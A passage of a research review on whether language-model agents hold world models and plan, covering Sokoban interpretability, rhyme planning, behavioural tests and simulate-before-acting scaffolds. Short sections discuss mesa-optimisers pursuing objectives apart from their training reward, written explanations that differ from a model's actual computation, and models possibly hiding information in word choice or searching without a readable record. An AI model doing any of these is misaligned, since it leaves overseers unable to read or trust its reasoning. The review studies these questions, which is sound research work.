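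Language-model agents break two of the assumptions, because they see only part of the computer's state and usually pick their words with some randomness. Cifuentes (2026) dropped both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but with a looser error bound and the added condition that δ is below one half. Cifuentes also showed that far fewer goals are enough for deterministic agents in a fully visible environment.

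Cifuentes points out that in the theorem's version for partly hidden environments, goals concern the true state of the world, including parts the agent can't see, so an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell. One optimal strategy is to make a single informed choice and then move at random. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. The theorem might also be false if slowness were penalized. Real tasks usually reward speed, so the theorem gives only loose support for the claim that a capable coding agent must contain a model of the machine it works on.

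### A planner found inside a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on the game by model-free reinforcement learning. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a rival design with a built-in component for simulating the future.

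The network also solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when the researchers made it wait at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour like this, but a set of learned rules of thumb that take several rounds to compute might also improve with extra time.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They counted it as a planner only if it formed plans, it evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influenced its actions.

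To find the plans, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there later and from which side. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for five moves. In some levels, the network first formed a promising but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one.

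Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and its direction for the correct first move on the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels. The box result was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random changes.

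*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the algorithm in another network of this design. It identifies 59 channels that mark where the agent or a box will move and in which direction. Each channel is a grid of activations matching the board. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the 59.

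The weights connecting these channels extend a route by one square at a time, so they encode where each move leads. This is part of a transition model, which the network learned without anyone building it in. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, the network produces negative values that travel back along the route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network therefore predicts consequences and selects between alternatives when it acts, so it is model-based by the decision-time definition even though its training was model-free.

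Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an existing example of a mesa-optimiser, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself pursues goals by internal reasoning. The network's objective differs slightly from the training reward. The reward included a small penalty for every step, but the network's values for a route don't depend on the route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one.

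How far this carries over to language models is uncertain, because the network's design suits the game. Its memory has a place for every square, so it can extend a route using only neighbouring places. When Guez and colleagues used a recurrent network without this spatial layout, it solved 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

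### Rhymes and maps in language models

The best-known evidence from a large language model concerns poetry. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), Lindsey and colleagues were the first to study implicit planning in poetry generation. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote towards "habit" instead. The intervention changed the rhyme only when applied at the line break. Across 25 poems, forcing in an unrelated target word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

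This shows that a model can settle on an end point and write towards it. Nobody has shown that the model predicts how each candidate line would turn out and compares the results, as the Sokoban network does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, although their tools may have missed some. *What's the plan?* adds that a system can rhyme well with quite limited planning, as earlier and much simpler poetry generators did.

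Evidence from other models is mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen-3, an open-weight model family, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the job title that follows. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. In rhyming couplets, even the large models kept track of the rhyme but, unlike Claude, didn't shape the earlier words to lead up to it. The Qwen study counts something as planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model to produce it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between information that a probe can read and information that drives the output. This distinction matters because, in the Sokoban work, Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had partly relied on channels that merely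 correlated with the plan.

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) examines how training data affects whether a network learns a map. The researchers trained small language models (124 million parameters each) on a million four-by-four grids whose squares had random two-letter names. One model learned to predict the next step in random walks. Another was given a walk that visited each of the 16 squares once and learned to write the shortest path between two of them. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of this second model to write shortest paths when given random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead.

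| Training | Result on grids of the trained size | Result on larger grids | Internal method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict random walks | Over 96% of next steps, given more than 30 steps of context | 98.3% of next steps on 5×5 | Map of coordinates by layer 8 |
| Shortest paths after full tours | 100% of paths | 3.6% of edge-to-edge paths on 5×5 | Tracks the listed moves |
| The same, then shortest paths after random walks | Over 97% of paths | 42.2% of paths on 5×5 | Tracks the listed moves |

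To identify each model's method, the researchers erased its record of past directions at different layers and tested whether it could still complete a loop. In the random-walk model, early erasure reduced accuracy on longer loops to almost zero, but erasure from layer 8 onwards did not reduce it. By then the model had computed its position and no longer needed the record. The shortest-path models depended on the record throughout, even after the extra fine-tuning.

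The models that had practised finding routes therefore lacked a map comparable to that of the random-walk model, which had never practised finding them. If this pattern holds at larger scale, a language model's knowledge of how the world works would more likely come from imitation pretraining, and later training on narrow tasks might add little to it. However, the shortest-path models were also trained only on their answers, while the random-walk model was trained on whole sequences, so the difference may partly reflect which text the network had to predict. NVIDIA's midtraining similarly excluded the computer's replies from the objective.

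### Search within one pass and search in writing

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge doubts that current networks can contain powerful planners, because search needs repetition and branching, whereas a language model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, with no loops. His view is tentative and applies only to what happens within one pass.

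The Sokoban agents are only a partial counterexample, because their networks loop three times per move and carry an unfinished plan from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without recurrence, so a fixed number of layers limits how far a search can go but doesn't rule it out.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measured that limit with simple graph-search problems in which each extra step of look-ahead repeats the same computation. OpenAI's GPT-4o learned on its own to plan only two steps further ahead in one pass than a small eight-layer transformer did. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt with examples but not fine-tune, managed at most seven steps. Larger models mainly handled more branches at each step, not longer routes. Seven steps would be plenty for the six rooms but not for a hard Sokoban level. Graph problems may not represent every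 kind of internal reasoning.

Written reasoning removes much of this limit. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but it can't send its own result back down to them. Writing a token sends a result back down, because the first layer takes that token as input on the next pass. A 60-layer network performs at most 60 layer computations in sequence before it writes a token. Over 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can perform up to 60,000 in sequence. The model can also write that one approach failed and try another, which gives it the branching that Millidge says a single pass lacks. Bush and colleagues compare how their agent revises its plans with the self-correction in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

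Inside each pass, the model still seems to look only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes on a model's activations to predict the next eight tokens of its written reasoning. The right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy fell for later ones. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. This is compatible with the rhyme results, because a network can represent a distant end point without working out the words in between. The probes may also miss information that the network stores in a form too complicated for them to detect.

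The reply to Millidge works only if the written steps affect the final choice. A model could choose a command in one pass and then write a comparison that justifies it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, although internally it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. A plausible written account can therefore differ from the computation, but Haiku gave this one after answering, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before a choice has no effect on it. To test for an effect, researchers would have to alter the written comparison and check whether the choice changes, as Bush and colleagues did with the routes in Sokoban.

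If a model has to write out its deep search as text, people can read it, and *The Depth Ceiling* treats this as a reason to monitor written reasoning. Millidge suggests that a model might hide information for later passes in its choice of words, though he thinks this would be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction. Developers could also make it possible for models to search deeply without writing. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trained models to run their internal state several steps ahead before choosing a token, which improved their results on planning puzzles such as Sudoku. The method is still expensive to train, but a large model that used it could search more deeply without leaving a readable record.

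## Behavioural tests of cognitive maps and planning

Outside researchers usually can't inspect the activations of the strongest commercial models, but they can change a task and watch how a model responds. Psychologists have the same problem with rats and people, and many behavioural tests for language models are adapted from their experiments. Several test for a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places or events connect, which an agent can use to find routes it has never taken.

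### What counts as model-based behaviour

Momennejad and colleagues wrote shortcut and detour tests for the same building, in addition to revaluation tests such as the door swap in the lobby. In the shortcut test, the lobby has a new door to a new room 7, which leads directly to the room with 50 dollars. In the detour test, the usual door to that room no longer opens, but rooms 7 and 8 provide another way in.

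| Test | What happens | Model-based choice | Habitual choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward revaluation | A chest's contents change | The route now worth more | The old favourite |
| Transition revaluation | Later doors swap destinations | The route now leading to more money | The old favourite |
| Shortcut | A new door offers a shorter way | The new door, at the first opportunity | The old favourite, since the new door has no stored value |
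| Detour | The old route closes near its end | The best route still open | The old favourite, until its value has fallen |
| Two-step task | A reward follows an unusual transition | The other option | The same option again |

The two-step task doesn't need a sudden change. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 people each made about 200 pairs of choices. They first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y otherwise, while B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

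Planners and habitual agents respond differently when A leads to Y, which is the rare transition, and the choice there earns money. A habitual agent becomes more likely to choose A again because it received money after choosing A. A planner instead raises its estimate of Y. If that estimate rises by 0.10, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the planner becomes more likely to choose B. A reward therefore makes a planner more likely to repeat its first choice after a common transition and less likely to after a rare one, while it makes a purely habitual agent more likely to repeat that choice in both cases.

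People showed both effects. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

The task can misclassify agents in both directions. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original version gives people little incentive to be model-based, so a habitual result may only mean that planning wasn't worth the effort. An agent could also produce the planner's pattern by following a fixed rule: after a reward, repeat the choice if the transition was common and switch if it was rare. This agent would need to tell common transitions from rare ones, but it would never compare predicted outcomes.

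### CogEval and CogBench

CogEval, the 2023 study by Momennejad and colleagues, found that none of the eight language models it tested planned reliably. The researchers wrote prompts based on six graphs, from simple lines and trees to dense clusters, and presented the points on each graph as rooms, people or objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It scored 0.56 on ordinary shortcuts and 0.55 on ordinary detours.

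An agent that uses a successor representation can adapt when rewards change, but not when the transitions between states change. GPT-4 didn't show this pattern. It scored 0.67 in one reward revaluation condition, 0.21 in another where the changed reward required a new policy, and 0.60 in transition revaluation.

The worst failures came in graphs made of tightly linked clusters. With randomness turned off, GPT-4 failed in all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a point one cluster away. The models gave routes that used nonexistent connections, were longer than necessary or went in circles, even though the models could correctly list which points were connected. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the prompts for small graphs already spelled out every complete route, so a model had to alter only one step of a route it had read. The prompts for clustered graphs gave only single connections,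 so the model had to assemble the route itself.

Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its score on ordinary shortcuts from 0.56 to 1.00. The same kind of prompt did not improve its score on shortcuts that used a teleporter.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 models a text version of the two-step task. It added each choice and its outcome to the prompt, so the models could learn without changing their weights. Models with more parameters were more model-based, while the amount of training data and whether it included code made no clear difference. GPT-4 was more model-based than the average person.

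Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested two prompting methods on five models. Asking the models to break the problem into smaller steps raised the model-based score by 65%, and asking them to identify the relevant concepts and principles before answering raised it by 119%. The weights stayed the same, so two sentences at the end of a prompt can change how model-based a language model appears. This is another reason to apply the decision-time definition to single decisions and not to whole models.

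### Problems from a planning competition

Newer models do far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners, which search for a plan by explicit algorithms. It uses 360 new problems in eight domains from an international competition for planning software. The domains include stacking blocks, delivering packages and Sokoban. Each prompt gave the actions, their conditions and effects, the starting state and the goal, all in a formal language. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

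| System | Solved with meaningful names | Solved with scrambled names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Scrambling replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner but removes the hints a language model could take from words like "truck" and "drive". Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for problems that require reasoning.

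Gemini's written reasoning shows that it still recognised four of the eight domains after scrambling, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it solved seven fewer problems across those four domains and seven fewer across the other four, which suggests that recognition wasn't the main reason for its success.

A model can produce a correct plan without searching for it. In the block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This well-known method always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives, so in Millidge's terms it is closer to amortised than to direct optimisation. Sokoban has no comparable method, and Gemini solved 15 of its 45 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini's biggest lead over Scorpion Maidu was in Childsnack, a domain with repetitive action patterns, where it solved 44 problems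 and Scorpion Maidu solved 23.

Even so, it would be hard to explain all 245 solutions as recipes, and the written reasoning showed general problem-solving techniques as well as domain-specific strategies. Gemini used far more computation than the classical planners. They typically needed seconds on one processor core, while Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

### Tracking actions and finding what is reachable

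*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks planning into eight kinds of question, with 130 examples of each. Some are about single actions, such as which actions are possible now or what state an action will lead to. Others are about all the sequences of actions possible from the current state, such as whether any of them could make a given fact true. The paper tests open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters.

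They then compared statistical models of the right and wrong answers. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, in which the chance that a language model i answers question j correctly is

p = σ(θ₁ᵢ − b₁ⱼ) × σ(θ₂ᵢ − b₂ⱼ)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's levels of the two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's demands on them, and σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two numbers are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers were 0.9 and 0.1, the language model would answer correctly only 9% of the time.

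Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which covers single actions and their results, from structural enumeration, which covers what is reachable. Operational reasoning improved with model size and written reasoning, but structural enumeration barely changed. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 76% of questions about the state that follows from given actions, but only 7% of questions about actions that could never become possible.

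Operational reasoning resembles having a transition model, and structural enumeration resembles the search a planner does with that model. An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this reading. Giving Qwen3.5-27B a verified list of everything reachable raised its accuracy on questions about reachable facts from 57% to 70%. When Qwen had to write a program to produce the list, its accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly or listed the states incorrectly.

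These results may not extend to the largest models, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. Gemini's performance could mean that the ability to explore possibilities appears at larger scale or with different training. It could also mean that a model can solve many competition problems without much exploration. Testing Gemini on structural enumeration would help decide between these explanations.

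### A coarse map and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of the network. GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, moved towards a goal through square grids with walls, and the prompt showed the whole grid. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

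A probe could identify about 70 to 75% of the grid's squares from the network's activations just before the network began to reason. The probe placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but often missed walls. After the reasoning, its accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode.

On average, 58% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. I think the evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the agent's moves overall fitted the true grid better than the decoded one. The decoded map is therefore an imperfect guide to whatever the agent was using. It also falls short of the definition by Li and colleagues. In one setting, a simple linear probe recovered only 39% of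 squares, while the more complex probe recovered 76%. The prompt also already contained the grid, and changing the activations at a single layer didn't change the agent's behaviour.

Another experiment placed a key in a grid that had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. When a grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. A planner with a correct model of the grid whose only goal was the exit would have no reason to detour for the key.

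### Having an ability and using it

A model can also fail a planning task because it doesn't make full use of abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the agent's capabilities − random result)

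Suppose random choices produce 15 cm towers on average, and the agent could build 18 cm towers if it measured blocks as well as it does when measuring is its only task. If its towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that contained random errors. They could repeat measurements to improve their estimates. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and a prompt telling them to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

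All of these are older models. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. They also note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. The result still matters for interpreting the other tests, because an agent that produces a poor plan may have been able to find a better one.

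### When agents with world models fail

Some of the best-known agents with built-in world models fail revaluation tests. In one such test, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), the agent first learns to head for a goal with a reward of 4 rather than one with a reward of 2. The experimenters then lower the first goal's reward to 1 and temporarily confine the agent to a small area around it. To pass, the agent must learn from this experience to head for the other goal from everywhere outside that area, without first revisiting those places.

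*The LoCA Regret* (2020) reports that MuZero did much better than a model-free learner on a simple driving task but fell well short of ideal model-based behaviour. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn world models from images, also adapted poorly. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found the same failure in the standard versions of PlaNet and Dreamer.

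To see why, Wan and colleagues built three simple agents that stored their world models in tables. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted to the change. Another updated a state's value only while the agent was in that state, so distant states kept their old values. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's failure. The third predicted two steps ahead as if it would still choose the step in between the way it had before the change. The successor representation has a similar weakness.

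The scores were also misleading. After the change, a model-free agent collected more reward than the two world-model agents that failed, because it kept going to the old goal and receiving a reward of 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and received nothing.

So failing a revaluation test doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model. The test measures how far the effect of a local change spreads to the agent's choices elsewhere, which is what someone worried about its behaviour in new situations would want to know.

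### Maps in the prompt and maps in the weights

Language models usually take these tests under easier conditions than MuZero or a rat, because the prompt contains the whole layout and the change. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge that people in the original experiments learned the layout gradually, one state at a time. The competition problems also supply the exact transition rules. Solving them shows that a language model can plan with a world model it has been given, but not whether it learned a usable world model of anything during training.

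*Latent learning* (2025) suggests that knowledge in the weights is harder to use in this way. Latent learning is learning something that has no use now but may help with a later task, as Tolman's rats did in their maze. The paper argues that networks often fail at this when the information is stored only in their weights. One example is the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on "A is B" can't answer questions about B. The paper links this to failures in navigation. Performance improved when an idealised retrieval mechanism, which always found the relevant past experiences, added them to the system's input.

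A coding agent might therefore plan well when working with a file it has just read, but poorly when working with a library it knows only from training. A scaffold that finds the right documents and adds them to the context could make the same network behave much more like a planner.

### Old habits in changed tasks

The tests so far don't reveal what happens when a change conflicts with a habit that developers trained into the agent. Several experiments on agents fine-tuned to imitate recorded runs suggest that such habits can be stubborn:

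- In a simulated web shop, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) renamed the action "click" to "press". The fine-tuned agents kept using "click" even after the environment listed the valid actions. Models without this fine-tuning almost never did.
- *Align While Search* (2025) moved the objects that an agent had to find but kept a similar room layout. In 84.5% of searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order it had learned in training.

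Reinforcement learning may produce more flexible behaviour than imitation training. In examples from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World* (2026), an imitation-trained agent tended to call an old tool after the tool descriptions changed, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning sometimes called the new one directly.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, ran an experiment much closer to the lever tests on rats. They kept an agent's history and current observation fixed but replaced its task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. For example, an agent that had been about to choose a blue product might now need a red one. They counted how often agents still took the old action.

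In most settings, this became more frequent as fine-tuning went on, much as the rats with 500 rewarded presses kept pressing. The problem remained even in a version of the training data where each response began by restating the task. In one case, the agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Liu and colleagues also trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, and it too repeated old actions more often after training. This is weak evidence against the hope that reinforcement learning prevents habits, since it comes from a single small model.

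They tested larger models differently, putting "xxxx" in place of the task description and inviting the model to ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81% of responses in a household game, 37% in a science game and 95% in a web shop. In the household game, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, but in only 29% when there was an open choice. A planner could sensibly guess the missing goal from its recent actions, so these results are weaker evidence of habit than those from the replaced tasks, but they do show that the situation alone can prompt an action.

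In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied when outcome-based reinforcement learning makes an agent stubborn. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games with tasks such as opening a chest. In a normal game, a key works 80% of the time. In a changed game, the key never works, but another tool, such as a hammer, always does.

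If 5% of chests have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

π is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the agent has one try left, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is better once π is above about 44%. The best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

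Before reinforcement learning, the models copied the mixed behaviour in their training games. They gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%, so the models became less likely to switch too early and more likely to switch when it helped.

However, none of 90 training runs learned to switch when the training games used the hammer in at most one of every 232 decisions after two failures. Reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key and reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch. A run had about even odds of learning to switch if it was expected to produce 35 groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won.

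Runs that learned to switch usually learned it for all nine tested rules at once. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one rule during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general policy of trying another tool after repeated failures. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used models with at most 85 million parameters, far smaller than any commercial agent. If the same holds for larger models, whether reinforcement learning entrenches a habit will depend largely on how often the agent already tries something else when the habit fails.

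## Agents that use a language model to simulate outcomes before acting

Developers can train an agent to consider alternatives to its habits, or they can write the planning into the scaffold.

### The loop

At each step, the scaffold does the following:

1. It shows a language model the task and the current observation, such as a web page, and asks for several candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, it asks a language model to describe what would happen.
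3. It asks a language model to score each predicted outcome by how far it advances the task.
4. It carries out the action with the highest score.
5. It observes the real result and starts again, until the task is complete or the agent reaches a step limit.

The same model can fill all three roles. The rule for choosing an action is

a* = argmax over a in A of E[V(ŝ, g)], with ŝ drawn from P̂(ŝ | o, a)

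Here o is the observation, A is the set of candidate actions, g is the task and ŝ is the simulated next state. P̂ is the language model's predictions and V is the scorer. In practice, the scaffold runs a few simulations per action and averages their scores.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, illustrate the loop with a shopping site. Their system, WebDreamer, chooses between clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicts how each action would change the page, then proposes a second action and predicts its result too. It rates each simulated sequence several times as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). "Electronics" has the highest average, 0.8, so WebDreamer clicks it and plans again from the page that actually loads.

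### From stacked blocks to live websites

In 2023, Hao and colleagues built Reasoning via Planning, in which one language model both proposed steps and predicted their results. The system used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of steps, focusing on those that have scored well. It scored each step by combining the probability the model gave to the action, the model's confidence in the predicted state and the model's own evaluation of the step. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, this let a model with 33 billion parameters beat GPT-4, which used step-by-step reasoning, on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle.

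Websites make simulation more attractive, because an agent can't take back an order it has placed. A tree search that really clicks has to return to earlier pages, which is possible on a test copy of a site but often not on the live one. Gu and colleagues compared the approaches by the share of tasks completed:

| Benchmark | Acting directly | WebDreamer with GPT-4o | Tree search with real clicks |
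| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisualWebArena (test copies of sites) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live (live sites) | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not feasible |

On the shopping tasks in VisualWebArena, acting directly took an average of 88 seconds, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 786 for tree search. The largest gain is less reliable than it appears because it comes from only 100 tasks.

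Most later systems keep the loop but change the predictor. *R-WoM* (2026) retrieves tutorials for the software and predicts several steps in a single piece of reasoning. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) simulates calls to software tools and revises the whole plan before running any of them. For programming, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a system that writes simulated test reports for candidate patches and runs the slow real tests only on the patch that looks best. Developers also use such simulators in place of real environments during training, which is the purpose of *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026).

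*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a predictor to describe how one action's outcome differs from another's. An accurate description of the next page doesn't help an agent choose an action if it mostly covers things that would be the same whichever action the agent took. During training, a judge therefore saw the prediction and two real pages, one produced by the action in question and one by a different action. The predictor earned a reward when the judge could tell which page the prediction described. Rankers that saw the predictions ranked actions better than rankers that didn't, and agents using the predictions completed more tasks on WebArena-Lite.

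### What the simulations add

To test whether simulation mattered, Gu and colleagues removed it and had the scorer rate the actions alone. Most of the gain disappeared. But this also removed text about each candidate action, and that text might help the scorer for reasons other than foresight.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, separated the two by keeping the loop fixed and changing only the note that the scorer read about each action. Their agents did household tasks in a text game, for which a classical planner could work out the best action exactly. The results for Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, were:

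| Note about each action | Best action chosen at single decisions | Tasks completed over whole games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| The model's predictions, shuffled between actions | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| The true result | 93.8% | 88.8% |

The model's own predictions did not improve single decisions, although true predictions helped a great deal. Over whole games, the model's predictions helped as much as true ones, even though the objects it predicted finding were there only 32% of the time. A reminder containing no prediction produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the simulation mainly restates the model's existing beliefs when the scorer needs them, so the scorer doesn't have to search a long history. The agent returned less often to places it had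 already checked.

For the other large model, Gemma-4-31B, whether predictions helped depends on the baseline. Adding predictions when scoring actions raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but the rate was 77.6% without any scoring.

Better predictions may not help if the scorer can't use them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, replaced predictions with real screenshots, taken by running each candidate action and then resetting the machine. With a tutorial for each task, Qwen3.8-27B completed 71.0% of desktop tasks without look-ahead and between 70.1% and 72.3% with the real screenshots. The most common problem in the failures was that the agent misjudged whether the task was finished. Without tutorials, real screenshots from two steps ahead raised the share of tasks that an older model, Qwen3-VL-32B, completed within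 15 steps from 43.8% to 48.0%, while WebDreamer's written predictions didn't raise it.

*Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that predicted screens helped slightly when stronger models scored them. On 3,000 recorded steps in Android apps, an agent's first choice matched the recorded action 43.8% of the time. Scoring the predicted screens for candidate actions raised this by 1.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scorer and 2.5 with Claude Opus 4.8. A small scorer trained on recorded actions reached 50.1% without any predictions, and adding predicted screens to its training and input made no detectable difference to its rankings. This conflicts with *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, where rankers did better with predictions than without them. One possible reason is that Tang and colleagues' predictions were meant to reproduce the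 whole next screen rather than to show how the candidates differ.

It is unclear whether current reasoning models still gain from simulation. The closest evidence is *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), which let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. GPT-5's average success on four games and robot tasks went from 47% to 48%. GPT-5 improved on two puzzles where careless moves are penalized, from 77% to 89% on one and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban, but it used the simulator in only 21% of tasks. Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, often because they kept replanning without making progress. Forcing the models to use it lowered average success further.

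A reasoning model can already predict and compare outcomes in its written reasoning, so a scaffold that makes it do so may duplicate that work. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. On present evidence, simulation helps most when it gives the scorer information it lacks. In the household game, Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.0 percentage points on single decisions when it used predictions written by the larger Qwen model, but gained nothing from its own predictions.

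### Looking ten steps ahead

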